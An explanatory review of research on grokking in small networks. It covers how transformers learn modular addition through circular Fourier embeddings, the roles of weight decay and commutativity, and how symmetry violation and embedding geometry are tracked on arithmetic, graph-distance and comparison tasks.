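# Task symmetry and generalisation in neural networks: when a model learns a rule and when it memorises

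## Memorising examples, learning rules, and what task symmetry means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, comparing its answers with the correct ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough of these steps, the network usually answers the examples correctly, but correct answers alone aren't enough to tell whether it has learned the rule that leads from question to answer or stored the answers one by one.

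Researchers have studied the difference between memorising examples and learning a rule on small artificial tasks, such as adding hours on a clock face, where they know the rule and can check every possible question. Many of these tasks have symmetries, meaning that certain changes to the question leave the right answer the same or change it predictably. For instance, 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 have the same answer. Work that began in 2022 has led to the proposal that such symmetries move a network from memorising examples to learning the rule, and that a geometric pattern inside the trained network is a trace of that rule.

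### What training accuracy leaves open

Experimenters split their examples into a training set and a held-out set kept for testing. Generalisation means giving right answers on inputs that were not in the training data. Memorisation means fitting the training examples in a way that does not carry over to held-out ones.

A lookup table of the training set would score 100% on that set, so a network with perfect training accuracy may have learned a rule or only memorised its examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary networks can memorise. They trained Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and then trained it afresh after replacing every label with a random one. It reached 100% training accuracy both times. On held-out photographs, it scored 85.75%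 after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is about what guessing gives. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly fitted the same random labels still gave substantially different outputs on unseen inputs.

A network can even score higher on its training data while having learned the rule less well. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) studied modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p (a clock adds modulo 12). They trained small networks on half of all possible sums and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, a network reproduced the wrong answers in its training set and still got nearly all held-out sums right. With enough weight decay, the network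 gave the true sums even where its training data had false ones, so its training accuracy settled near 65% while its held-out accuracy reached 100%. One network can therefore contain both the rule and memorised exceptions. When Doshi and colleagues deleted the neurons whose weights lacked a regular wave pattern, accuracy on the false answers fell, but accuracy on held-out sums stayed high.

### The first grokking experiments

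Most of this research uses tables from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a short paper from OpenAI. Each square table shows an operation that combines two symbols into a third, with a row for every first symbol and a column for every second. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a random part of the cells and then had it fill in the rest.

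The network had no information about what the symbols stood for. It represented each symbol by an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and that training adjusts along with the other weights. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in space, and the arrangement of these points is the network's representational geometry. The symbols have no built-in meaning, so addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are the same task for the network, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other.

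The best-known run used division modulo 97 with half of the cells in the training set. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. Power and colleagues used the name grokking for generalisation that arrives abruptly, long after the network has fitted the training examples. For this run they left out weight decay and allowed ten times their usual number of steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. With larger training sets the two accuracy curves tended to rise together, so the long delay is a feature of learning from scarce data rather than of rule learning in general.

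Networks can take much longer to generalise when they have less training data. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table of permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes to training that Power and colleagues tried. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the delay in 384 configurations of a different small network on modular arithmetic. Doubling the data made generalisation come about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width made it come only about 1.2 times sooner. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats high training accuracy, the learning of a useful feature, and high held-out accuracy as three separate events, and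 warns that the gaps between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

In a short passage on symmetry, Power and colleagues note that some of their operations give the same answer when the two operands are swapped: x + y, x × y, x² + y² and x² + xy + y². These tended to need less data for the network to generalise than similar operations without this symmetry, such as x − y, x / y and x² + xy + y² + x. Power and colleagues suspected that the architecture explained part of the difference, because a transformer can easily learn a function that doesn't depend on order by ignoring the symbols' positions. The network may also need less data because a symmetric operation has fewer separate facts. A table modulo 97 has 9,409 cells, but only 4,753 separate facts if order makes no difference.

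### Symmetry on a small table

The addition table modulo 5 has 25 cells, one for each ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 4. Swapping the operands turns 2 + 4 into 4 + 2, and both equal 1. A task symmetry is any change to the input, like this swap, that leaves the correct answer unchanged or changes it in a known way.

Symmetries form groups. A group is a set with an associative way of combining its elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and, for every element, an inverse that undoes it. The swap and "do nothing" form a group of two elements, since swapping twice restores the original cell. The numbers 0 to 4 under addition modulo 5 also form a group, in which 0 is the identity and 3 is the inverse of 2 because 2 + 3 = 0. This group is abelian, meaning that the order of combining does not matter. In these experiments, the network has to learn a group, and the changes one can make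 to its inputs also form a group.

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the symmetry can produce. Under the swap, 2 + 4 and 4 + 2 form one orbit, 3 + 3 forms an orbit by itself, and the 25 cells fall into 15 orbits. A function f is invariant if its value is the same across each orbit, which here means f(b, a) = f(a, b). Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, contrast this with equivariance, where the output changes in step with the input. For example, raising the first number by 1 raises the sum by 1, so 2 + 4 = 1 becomes 3 + 4 = 2. In general, f(a + k, b) = f(a, b) + k. Subtraction, which Power and colleagues counted among the operations without symmetry, is equivariant under the swap because b − a is the negative of a − b.

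Now suppose a network has seen only the row for 1, which is five of the 25 cells. Those five have no letter in the table below. A "c" marks the cells that follow by commutativity (a + b = b + a), and an "a" marks those that need associativity ((a + b) + c = a + (b + c)).

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 a | 1 c | 2 a | 3 a | 4 a |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 a | 3 c | 4 a | 0 a | 1 a |
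| **3** | 3 a | 4 c | 0 a | 1 a | 2 a |
| **4** | 4 a | 0 c | 1 a | 2 a | 3 a |

Commutativity fills only four cells, by reflecting the known row into a column. It can't fill the cell for 2 + 3, because the mirror image, 3 + 2, is also blank. Associativity can fill it using cells in the known row: 2 + 3 = (1 + 1) + 3 = 1 + (1 + 3) = 1 + 4 = 0. The same step fills the rest of the row for 2, then the row for 3 from the row for 2, and so on through the rows for 4 and 0. In this example, associativity alone would fill all twenty blanks.

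Which cells the network has seen matters as much as how many. If it had seen the row for 0 instead, commutativity would again supply four cells, but the other sixteen would remain undetermined even with associativity, because taking the larger of the two numbers is also commutative and associative and has the same row for 0.

The training cells in the experiments are chosen at random, so commutativity alone can fill only some of the blanks. If the training set contains 30% of the table, the mirror image of a blank off-diagonal cell has roughly a 30% chance of being in it. A network that had memorised its training set and learned only that a + b = b + a would therefore fill about 30% of the blanks correctly, plus some lucky guesses. To get close to 100%, it would have to learn more of the table's structure.

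### Symmetries and consistency conditions

You can swap the operands in a single question without knowing any answers. To check associativity for three numbers, however, you first have to look up a + b and b + c, because those answers determine which cells to compare. Transitivity also relates several answers, with two determining a third. In a task that compares people by age, if Ann is younger than Ben and Ben is younger than Cem, then Ann is younger than Cem. Laws that relate the answers to several inputs are better called consistency conditions. The comparison task also has a symmetry in the strict sense, since exchanging Ann and Ben turns "younger" into "older".

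Much of the literature uses "symmetry" for both. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) applies the word to commutativity, associativity, transitivity and an equality between distances along a shortest path. This is partly justified for groups. Once one knows the row for 1 in the addition table, "add 1" is a definite operation, and the associative law (1 + a) + b = 1 + (a + b) is the equivariance described above, since it means that raising the first number by 1 raises the answer by 1. Transitivity can't be restated this way, because the only reassignment of places that preserves the order of a finite ranking without ties is the one that leaves everyone where they are.

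Researchers can measure how far a network breaks either kind of law by comparing its predictions on inputs that the law links. The amount of disagreement is called symmetry violation. A network can have low symmetry violation and still give wrong answers. For example, a network that answered 0 to every sum modulo 5 would satisfy commutativity and associativity perfectly. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) makes the general point that a symmetry specifies which inputs a model must treat as equivalent, but not whether the model can tell the remaining ones apart. The model has to learn those distinctions from the training examples.

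### Three claims

Hwang and Park describe training on such tasks as a sequence in which the network first memorises, then acquires the symmetry and with it generalises, and finally arranges its embeddings in an orderly shape. Behind this account, and the earlier work it builds on, stand three claims:

1. Networks come to learn tasks with symmetry as rules instead of storing the examples.
2. Acquiring the symmetry is what brings generalisation.
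3. The geometry inside the network shows that this has happened.

Early experiments complicate the idea that networks learn symmetric tasks as rules. Power and colleagues found that networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 never generalised within the limit of 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table in the training set; they had in effect just memorised it. This operation does have a symmetry, because negating both x and y negates the answer. The symmetry only relates the cells in pairs, though, and a longer run might have ended differently. The network did generalise on an operation that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even, although no single group underlies that table. If the idea is right, it must depend on how much of the table a symmetry determines, and not merely on whether there is one.

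The claim that the symmetry *causes* generalisation is harder to test. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) studied a transformer learning addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table. They measured how often it gave a + b and b + a the same answer on pairs in its training set, and found that it did not respect the commutative law there until it grokked. This surprised them, since commutativity seems easier to learn. But most of those training pairs have their mirror image in the held-out set. The network already answers the training pair correctly, so it gives the mirror image the same answer only when it gets that held-out pair right. This measure can therefore hardly distinguish commutativity from generalisation.

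Experiments that change the training are more informative. When Tan and Huang penalised a network for giving different answers to a + b and b + a, it generalised sooner. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) reports mixed results from a similar test, which added the swapped pairs to the training data. For multiplication with 4,000 training examples, a network that had stalled at about 60% accuracy generalised fully. For addition, the average time to generalise fell from about 27,000 steps to 10,000 with 5,000 examples, but rose from about 15,000 to 32,000 with 4,000 examples. Both interventions also give the network information about held-out cells. If it learns that 2 + 4 = 1 and must answer 4 + 2 in the same way, it has in effect received another example. Part of any gain may therefore come from extra data, which Kataria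 found to help a lot. Extra data cannot explain all of Tan and Huang's gain, because swapped pairs cover only about 30% of the blanks in their table.

The case for using geometry as evidence goes back to *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022). In its simplified model, the network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the total to a decoder, which outputs the answer. Suppose the decoder has learned in training that 6 + 8 is 14. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, so that the four points form a parallelogram, the decoder must also output 14 for 5 + 9, even though that sum was not in its training data. The arrangement of the embeddings is what allows the model to answer the new question. Liu and colleagues predicted the model's accuracy from its embeddings, and the predictions matched the measured accuracy.

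Their model also shows that a network can have a symmetry before it learns the geometry it needs to generalise. It adds the two embeddings before doing anything else, so it obeys a + b = b + a from the start, but it still has to find the right arrangement of embeddings. Orderly structure can form even when there are no unseen examples to generalise to. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised form of training on the complete table of a group. They prove that each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation, one of the basic matrix patterns into which a group's structure splits, much as a sound splits into frequencies.

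Researchers also disagree about when structure appears in the embeddings. Liu and colleagues saw it appear together with generalisation, whereas Hwang and Park usually saw it afterwards and attribute this later structure mainly to weight decay. Without weight decay, their network still reached perfect held-out accuracy on modular addition. If they are right, a network may have learned the rule some time before its embeddings look orderly, so the absence of a pattern is weak evidence that the network hasn't learned the rule.

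## Modular addition: numbers arranged on a circle

Addition modulo a prime number p is the task on which researchers have gone furthest in reading a learned rule from a network's weights. The rule works like adding hours on a clock. Adding three hours moves the hour hand a quarter turn wherever it starts, and there is no need to subtract 12 when the hand passes the top. A network can add this way if it places the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle and adds their angles.

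### From numbers to angles and back

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm used by a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo p = 113. The network places the numbers on several circles at once. On a circle of frequency k, each number is k/p of a full turn from the one before, so the number a is at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. At frequency 1 the numbers are in their usual order, but at frequency 2 they go round the circle twice, so adjacent numbers on the circle are no longer consecutive.

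The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding of each number a supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point on the circle, for each frequency.
2. The middle of the network combines the coordinates of a and b into those of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
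3. The last layer compares the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 if the two angles coincide and is smaller otherwise.
4. The last layer also adds up these values over all the frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is the network's answer.

For example, 2 + 4 modulo 5 is 1. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are 72° apart, so 2 sits at 144°, with coordinates (−0.81, 0.59), and 4 sits at 288°, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (0.59 × −0.95) = 0.31, and the second gives (0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.95. The point (0.31, 0.95) lies at 72°, where the number 1 sits. The table shows the scores of all five candidates at frequency 1 and at frequency 2, where consecutive numbers are 144° apart.

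| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The two waves reinforce each other only at the right answer and cancel elsewhere. A single frequency would have been enough for five numbers, but 113 numbers crowd together, and on any one circle the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. A second circle arranges the numbers differently, so different wrong answers score close to the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. Over the five frequencies Nanda and colleagues found in their network, that answer would total about 1.4 if all five counted equally, compared with 5 for the right answer.

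The formula has the same symmetries as addition. Swapping a and b leaves a + b − c unchanged, and so does adding 1 to both a and c, which is the equivariance described in the previous section. All cells of the table with the same total therefore get the same scores, whether or not they were in the training set. A network that computed its answers only in this way would do no better on the training sums than on other sums.

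### Finding the circles and testing them

Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It fitted these quickly but generalised only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to the embeddings. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies stood out, and the later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In the middle layer, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five waves cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for every candidate answer to every sum.

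A network can contain a regular pattern without using it, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which delete part of a computation to see how the answers change. They measured the effect on the loss, the quantity that training reduces, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Deleting any of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Deleting any other frequency did not raise it, and deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.

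Nanda and colleagues repeated the test one layer earlier, on the activity of the neurons, where the five cosines and five sines correspond to ten directions. When they kept only those ten directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed the ten and kept the rest, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. The circles were therefore necessary for the network's answers and nearly sufficient. High held-out accuracy alone could not have established this, because it only measures whether a network answers new sums correctly.

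### Measuring the rule while it forms

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how much of it the network already had. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the key frequencies in the scores, which shows how well the circles would do by themselves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the key frequencies, which shows how well the network would do without the circles.

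During the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising its examples without using the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and held-out loss both stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was shifting from memorised answers to circles, even on sums it already got right. Held-out loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. Grokking looked sudden because the memorised solution had hidden the effect of a rule that formed gradually. Low held-out accuracy at pass 9,000 would therefore have been a poor guide to what the network had learned.

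*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. It also notes that researchers typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier stages in retrospect. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when their network would generalise.

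They attributed the change to weight decay, because computing answers with the circles takes smaller weights than storing them. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, meaning training methods that discourage overfitting. The survey reports a similar, later explanation, in which a memorising and a generalising mechanism compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. Weight decay is not always needed, as Hwang and Park's network showed.

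### A second algorithm on the same circle

Step 2 of the algorithm multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. A transformer can do this with attention, the component that uses the input symbols to set how much each one contributes. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention can't do this multiplication. It can only add the two embeddings and pass the result on. Both networks learned the task and arranged their embeddings in circles. The network with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network with constant attention used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

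The Pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. In the example modulo 5, three unordered pairs add up to 1: 3 + 3, 2 + 4 and 0 + 1. The midpoint of 3 and 3 is the point for 3, on the rim at 216°. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the same direction but much closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 0 and 1 lies on the opposite side, at 36°. All three midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each of the other totals has its own line, so the network can find the answer by determining which line is closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. Since a midpoint may lie on either side of the centre, the method needs absolute values, which simple neurons can easily produce, but it doesn't need multiplication.

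The formula for the score becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), where only the first factor is new. This factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it makes the method weak for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 both fall on the centre, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With this factor, swapping a and b still leaves the score unchanged, but raising a and c by 1 changes a − b and therefore the size of the score. A network using the Pizza method can therefore give answers that follow the shift symmetry even though its confidence varies with a − b.

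Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. When they reduced the embeddings of the constant-attention network to a single circle, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%. The network also had three other circles, which placed numbers close together if they were nearly opposite on the first three. With all six, it answered every sum correctly. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to do so, and its errors on a single circle did not depend on a − b.

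They also trained many transformers that mixed ordinary and constant attention in different proportions. The networks changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share before they changed. Both algorithms use circular embeddings, so a circle does not identify which one a network has learned. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. In some of the others the embeddings formed a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind these shapes for later study. The figures are low partly because the test for circularity was strict, requiring the four main directions of the embeddings to be almost pure waves. Networks that failed it could still answer every held-out sum correctly,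 so the lack of a clean circle does not mean that a network has memorised.

### How training selects the frequencies

Nothing in the task favours frequency 14 over frequency 15. If p is prime, renumbering the symbols can turn any circle into any other while preserving addition. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trace the choice of frequency to the network's random initial weights. They studied addition modulo 23 in a network with a single layer of 512 neurons, which first adds the embeddings of the two numbers. After training on the complete table, each neuron's input weights formed a single wave across the 23 numbers, and so did its output weights.

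At the start, a neuron's weights are a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. Each of these has an input wave of size α and an output wave of size β, and each wave has a phase, the position at which it peaks. In a trained neuron the output phase is twice the input phase. The misalignment D measures how far a frequency is from that relation. While the weights are still small, He and colleagues show, the sizes grow approximately at these rates:

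- rate of growth of α = 2p × α × β × cos(D)
- rate of growth of β = p × α² × cos(D)

Meanwhile, D moves towards zero, and does so faster for larger waves. A frequency that starts well aligned therefore grows sooner, and its growth and alignment then speed each other up. The frequencies within a neuron don't interact at this stage, so the starting weights determine which one comes to dominate. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment will very probably dominate the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism. Frequencies are also the irreducible representations of the group of numbers under addition modulo p, and He and colleagues extended the analysis to all finite groups in their later paper.

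A single neuron of this kind computes the answer poorly because its output combines the useful wave cos(w(x + y − j)), where j is the candidate answer, with two unwanted waves that depend on the neuron's phase. In a wide network the phases spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted waves cancel when the last layer adds up all the neurons, as independent errors do in a majority vote. The remaining sum has a peak at the right answer, x + y, and two false peaks, half as high, at 2x and 2y. Like the Pizza method, this network adds its embeddings first, and the false peaks come from the square of the factor that weakens that method. They do no harm once the weights are large enough to put the highest peak clearly above them.

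The theory covers only part of what happens in the earlier experiments. Its proofs assume small starting weights, neurons that square their input, and training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen sums for the network to infer. The theory explains why each neuron keeps one frequency, but not why the transformer of Nanda and colleagues ended up with only five of 56 frequencies. In He and colleagues' own network, all 11 frequencies remained.

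In a separate experiment, they trained on 75% of the table with weight decay and tested the network on the held-out sums. While the network was memorising, one frequency was already becoming dominant in each neuron, with the others present as noise. Weight decay then removed the noise, and held-out loss dropped sharply. Nanda and colleagues observed a different timeline, in which the key frequencies played no part in memorisation. The larger share of training data may explain the difference, because it makes the early stage more like training on the complete table.

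### What an orderly arrangement lets a network infer

Liu and colleagues worked out how much data a network needs before only one arrangement fits, using their simplified model, which adds two embeddings and sends the total to a decoder. If the decoder gives different outputs for different points, then any two training sums with the same answer must have pairs of embeddings that add up to the same point. Each such match gives an equation that the embeddings have to satisfy.

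Their example is ordinary addition, without remainders, of the numbers 0 to 5. If a + b and b + a count as one sum, there are 21 sums. Write E₀ to E₅ for the embeddings. The sums 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 are equal, so E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃. The sums 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 are also equal, so E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄. Adding the two equations and cancelling the shared terms gives E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃. The model must therefore treat 0 + 5 and 2 + 3 alike, although neither was in the training set, and if it later learns the answer to one it can answer the other. Two more pairs of equal sums constrain the embeddings further. Because 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, E₁ is halfway between E₀ and E₂, and because 2 + 4 = 3 + 3, E₃ is halfway between E₂ and E₄. Together, these equations force the six embeddings to be evenly spaced along a line.

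Liu and colleagues count eight training samples out of 21 for this, but 2 + 4 occurs in two of the four coincidences, so seven different sums are enough. These seven sums fix the arrangement but not all the answers. Their only totals are 2, 4 and 6, so they don't show which symbol stands for 5, for example. Adding one example of each of the eight missing totals brings the training set to fifteen sums, which determine the remaining six. This generalisation comes from the way sums with equal totals constrain each other, not from commutativity, which the model has from the start.

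A random training set fixes the arrangement only if it contains enough pairs of sums with the same answer. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that the chance of fixing the whole arrangement rises steeply when the training set includes about 40% of the sums, and trained networks showed the same threshold. Above it, more data made the embeddings settle faster. The model memorised when the decoder learned fast and the embeddings slowly, because the decoder then fitted the training sums before the embeddings had moved into place.

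The constraint is looser for modular addition. On a circle, two pairs with the same total add up to different points on the same line through the centre, and Liu and colleagues noted that a decoder divided into "pizza slices" would treat these points as equal. They also trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, and its embeddings formed a circle as it generalised. Part of this structure was already visible when they viewed the untrained embeddings along the main directions of the finished circle. The race between frequencies that He and colleagues described four years later may explain this.

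### How much comes from commutativity alone

A network could also answer some unseen sums with much less than a circle, by knowing only that a + b = b + a. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, give a formula for how far this reaches. Suppose a random share r of an m by m table is in the training set. A cell on the diagonal, such as 3 + 3, is its own mirror image, so training covers it with probability r. Any other cell counts as covered if the training set contains either the cell or its mirror image, which has probability 2r − r². Diagonal cells make up 1/m of the table, so the expected coverage is

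r/m + (1 − 1/m)(2r − r²).

For a 97 by 97 table with 30% seen, this comes to 50.8%. That includes the 30% the network saw in training, so only 20.8 points are new. The new cells are r(1 − 1/m) of the held-out cells, which confirms the earlier estimate of about 30% for a learner that knows only commutativity. The transformer trained by Nanda and colleagues also saw 30% of its table, but it got nearly all the held-out sums right.

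He and colleagues observed a network in this state. Their design adds the two embeddings first, so it obeys commutativity before any training. They trained it on 75% of the addition table modulo 23. At the end of the memorisation stage, it correctly answered all its training sums and every held-out sum whose mirror image it had seen, but got all the other held-out sums wrong. Its held-out accuracy was around 70%, close to the 72% the formula gives. The network had memorised the training sums and could answer them in either order, though its held-out accuracy alone might have suggested that it had learned most of addition.

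Tian and colleagues tested what happens without this help. They split the addition table modulo 97 in half, as in the standard experiment, but always put a + b and b + a on the same side, so a model could not use commutativity to work out a held-out cell from a training example. Their two-layer transformer grokked with the random split, but with the new split and the same training settings, held-out accuracy stayed low for all 150,000 passes in ten runs with different splits and starting weights. They call this result "anti-grokking".

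| Training set (table modulo 97) | Coverage | Held-out cells that commutativity fills |
|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 50.8% | 30% |
| Random 50% | 74.7% | 49% |
| 50%, mirrored pairs kept together | 50.0% | 0% |

The two halves of a mirrored pair contain the same fact, so the new split also left the network with fewer separate facts to learn from. Tian and colleagues tested whether this was the cause by varying coverage in two ways. When they made random training sets smaller, the network still grokked at 45% of the table, where coverage is 69.5%, but not fully at 40%, where it is 63.7%. When they kept only some of the mirrored pairs together, it grokked at a coverage of 68.0% but not fully at 64.8%. Coverage, not the number of training cells, predicted the outcome in both series. This suggests that the network was using commutativity, since otherwise a mirrored example would have helped as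 much as any other.

They propose that grokking occurs when only some of the weight settings that fit the training sums also fit the held-out sums, so training can find a setting that fits the training sums long before it finds one that fits both. On this view, late generalisation is a sign that the network has too little data for its size. In the runs that never generalised, some frequencies still stood out slightly, though far less than in a network that had grokked, so a faint wave pattern does not prove that a network is on its way to learning the rule.

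The threshold of about two thirds is specific to this training setup, which used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with strong weight decay on a random 30% of a slightly larger table. The training set's coverage was only 51%, almost the same as in the anti-grokking split, but the transformer generalised. Keeping mirrored pairs together does not by itself prevent generalisation either. Liu and colleagues counted a + b and b + a as a single sample in their simplified model, so no held-out sum had its mirror image in the training set. The model still learned to add once it was trained on enough of the table.

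## Arithmetic, graph distances and comparisons: does learning the symmetry bring generalisation?

To find out whether embeddings form circles only in modular addition or also under other laws, Hwang and Park trained networks on six modular operations, distances in graphs and comparisons between people. They propose that networks generalise on all of these tasks because they learn the task's symmetry, with weight decay playing a supporting role. This proposal is informative only if a network could learn the symmetry without already having the right answers, which is doubtful for modular addition.

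### Three families of tasks

The modular operations are x + y, x − y, (x + y)², (x + y)³, x × y and x + xy + y, all modulo 113. Adding 1 to the last one gives (x + 1)(y + 1), so it is multiplication with the inputs and output shifted by 1.

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges between some of them. In the graph tasks, the network receives two vertices and must give the number of edges on the shortest path between them. Hwang and Park used six graphs: a path and a closed cycle of 64 vertices each, a 7 by 7 grid, a cylinder of the same size, a 7 by 7 by 7 grid, and a seven-dimensional hypercube with 128 vertices. Modular addition is closely related to the cycle, since adding 1 moves a number one step around it.

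In the comparison tasks, each person has a unique combination of two or three attributes, such as age, height and weight. The network receives two people and a relation such as "older than", and outputs whether the relation holds, without ever receiving anyone's age.

| Family | Size | Share seen in training | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 113 numbers | 30% of pairs | Commutativity and associativity |
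| Graph distances | 49 to 343 vertices | 80% of pairs | Triangle equality |
| Comparisons | 49 or 27 people | 20% of comparisons | Transitivity |

For all three families, Hwang and Park used a one-layer transformer very similar to that of Nanda and colleagues and trained it for up to 100,000 passes. They set weight decay to 3 for the graphs and 1 for the other tasks.

### Measuring how far a network breaks a law

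A network may give x + y and y + x the same answer but with different confidence. Hwang and Park therefore compare whole lists of probabilities, which contain one probability for each possible answer. For two lists p and q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q) is the sum of pᵢ × log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all answers i. It is zero if the lists are identical and positive otherwise. KL(p, q) and KL(q, p) usually differ, so the measure averages them:

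violation = ½ × (KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)).

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the network gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other. The violation is then 0.44.

Hwang and Park measure associativity by comparing the predictions for (x + y) + z and x + (y + z). For operations that break these laws, they use a related identity. For example, subtraction satisfies x − (−y) = y − (−x), since both sides equal x + y.

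By the triangle equality, if b lies on a shortest path from a to c in a graph, the distance from a to c equals the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Hwang and Park treat the network's predictions for the two shorter distances as independent, combine them into a probability for each possible total, and compare the result with the network's direct prediction of the distance from a to c. For example, if the network gives the first distance a 100% chance of being 2, and the second an 80% chance of being 3 and a 20% chance of being 4, the combined prediction is 80% for a total of 5 and 20% for 6.

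For comparisons, they choose three people a, b and c in their true order and convert each prediction to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a relation holds to the probability that it doesn't. They then check whether the log-odds for a and b plus those for b and c equal the log-odds for a and c. This test is stricter than transitivity. A network with log-odds of 2 and 3 for the two steps and 2 for the direct comparison orders all three pairs correctly, but its violation is 0.17 because 2 + 3 does not equal 2. The violation disappears only if the network behaves as if each person had a score and the log-odds were differences between scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model from statistics.

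### Memorisation, symmetry acquisition and geometric organisation

Hwang and Park call their three stages memorisation, symmetry acquisition and geometric organisation. In the second stage, the symmetry violation falls while held-out accuracy rises to 100%. In the third, the embeddings collapse into fewer dimensions.

To track the last stage, the researchers counted the independent directions that each account for more than 1% of the variation among the embeddings. The embeddings ended up forming circles and helices for modular operations, and for the graph and comparison tasks they formed shapes that reflect the distances or rankings. The timing and sharpness of the stages varied between tasks, and the shape sometimes began to appear before the network had fully learned the symmetry.

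Two things could explain why a network learns a symmetry after it has fitted its training examples. Hwang and Park point out that the training set already contains mirrored pairs and associative combinations, so training repeatedly exposes the network to the pattern. The training loss can also keep falling after training accuracy is perfect, so the weights can keep changing.

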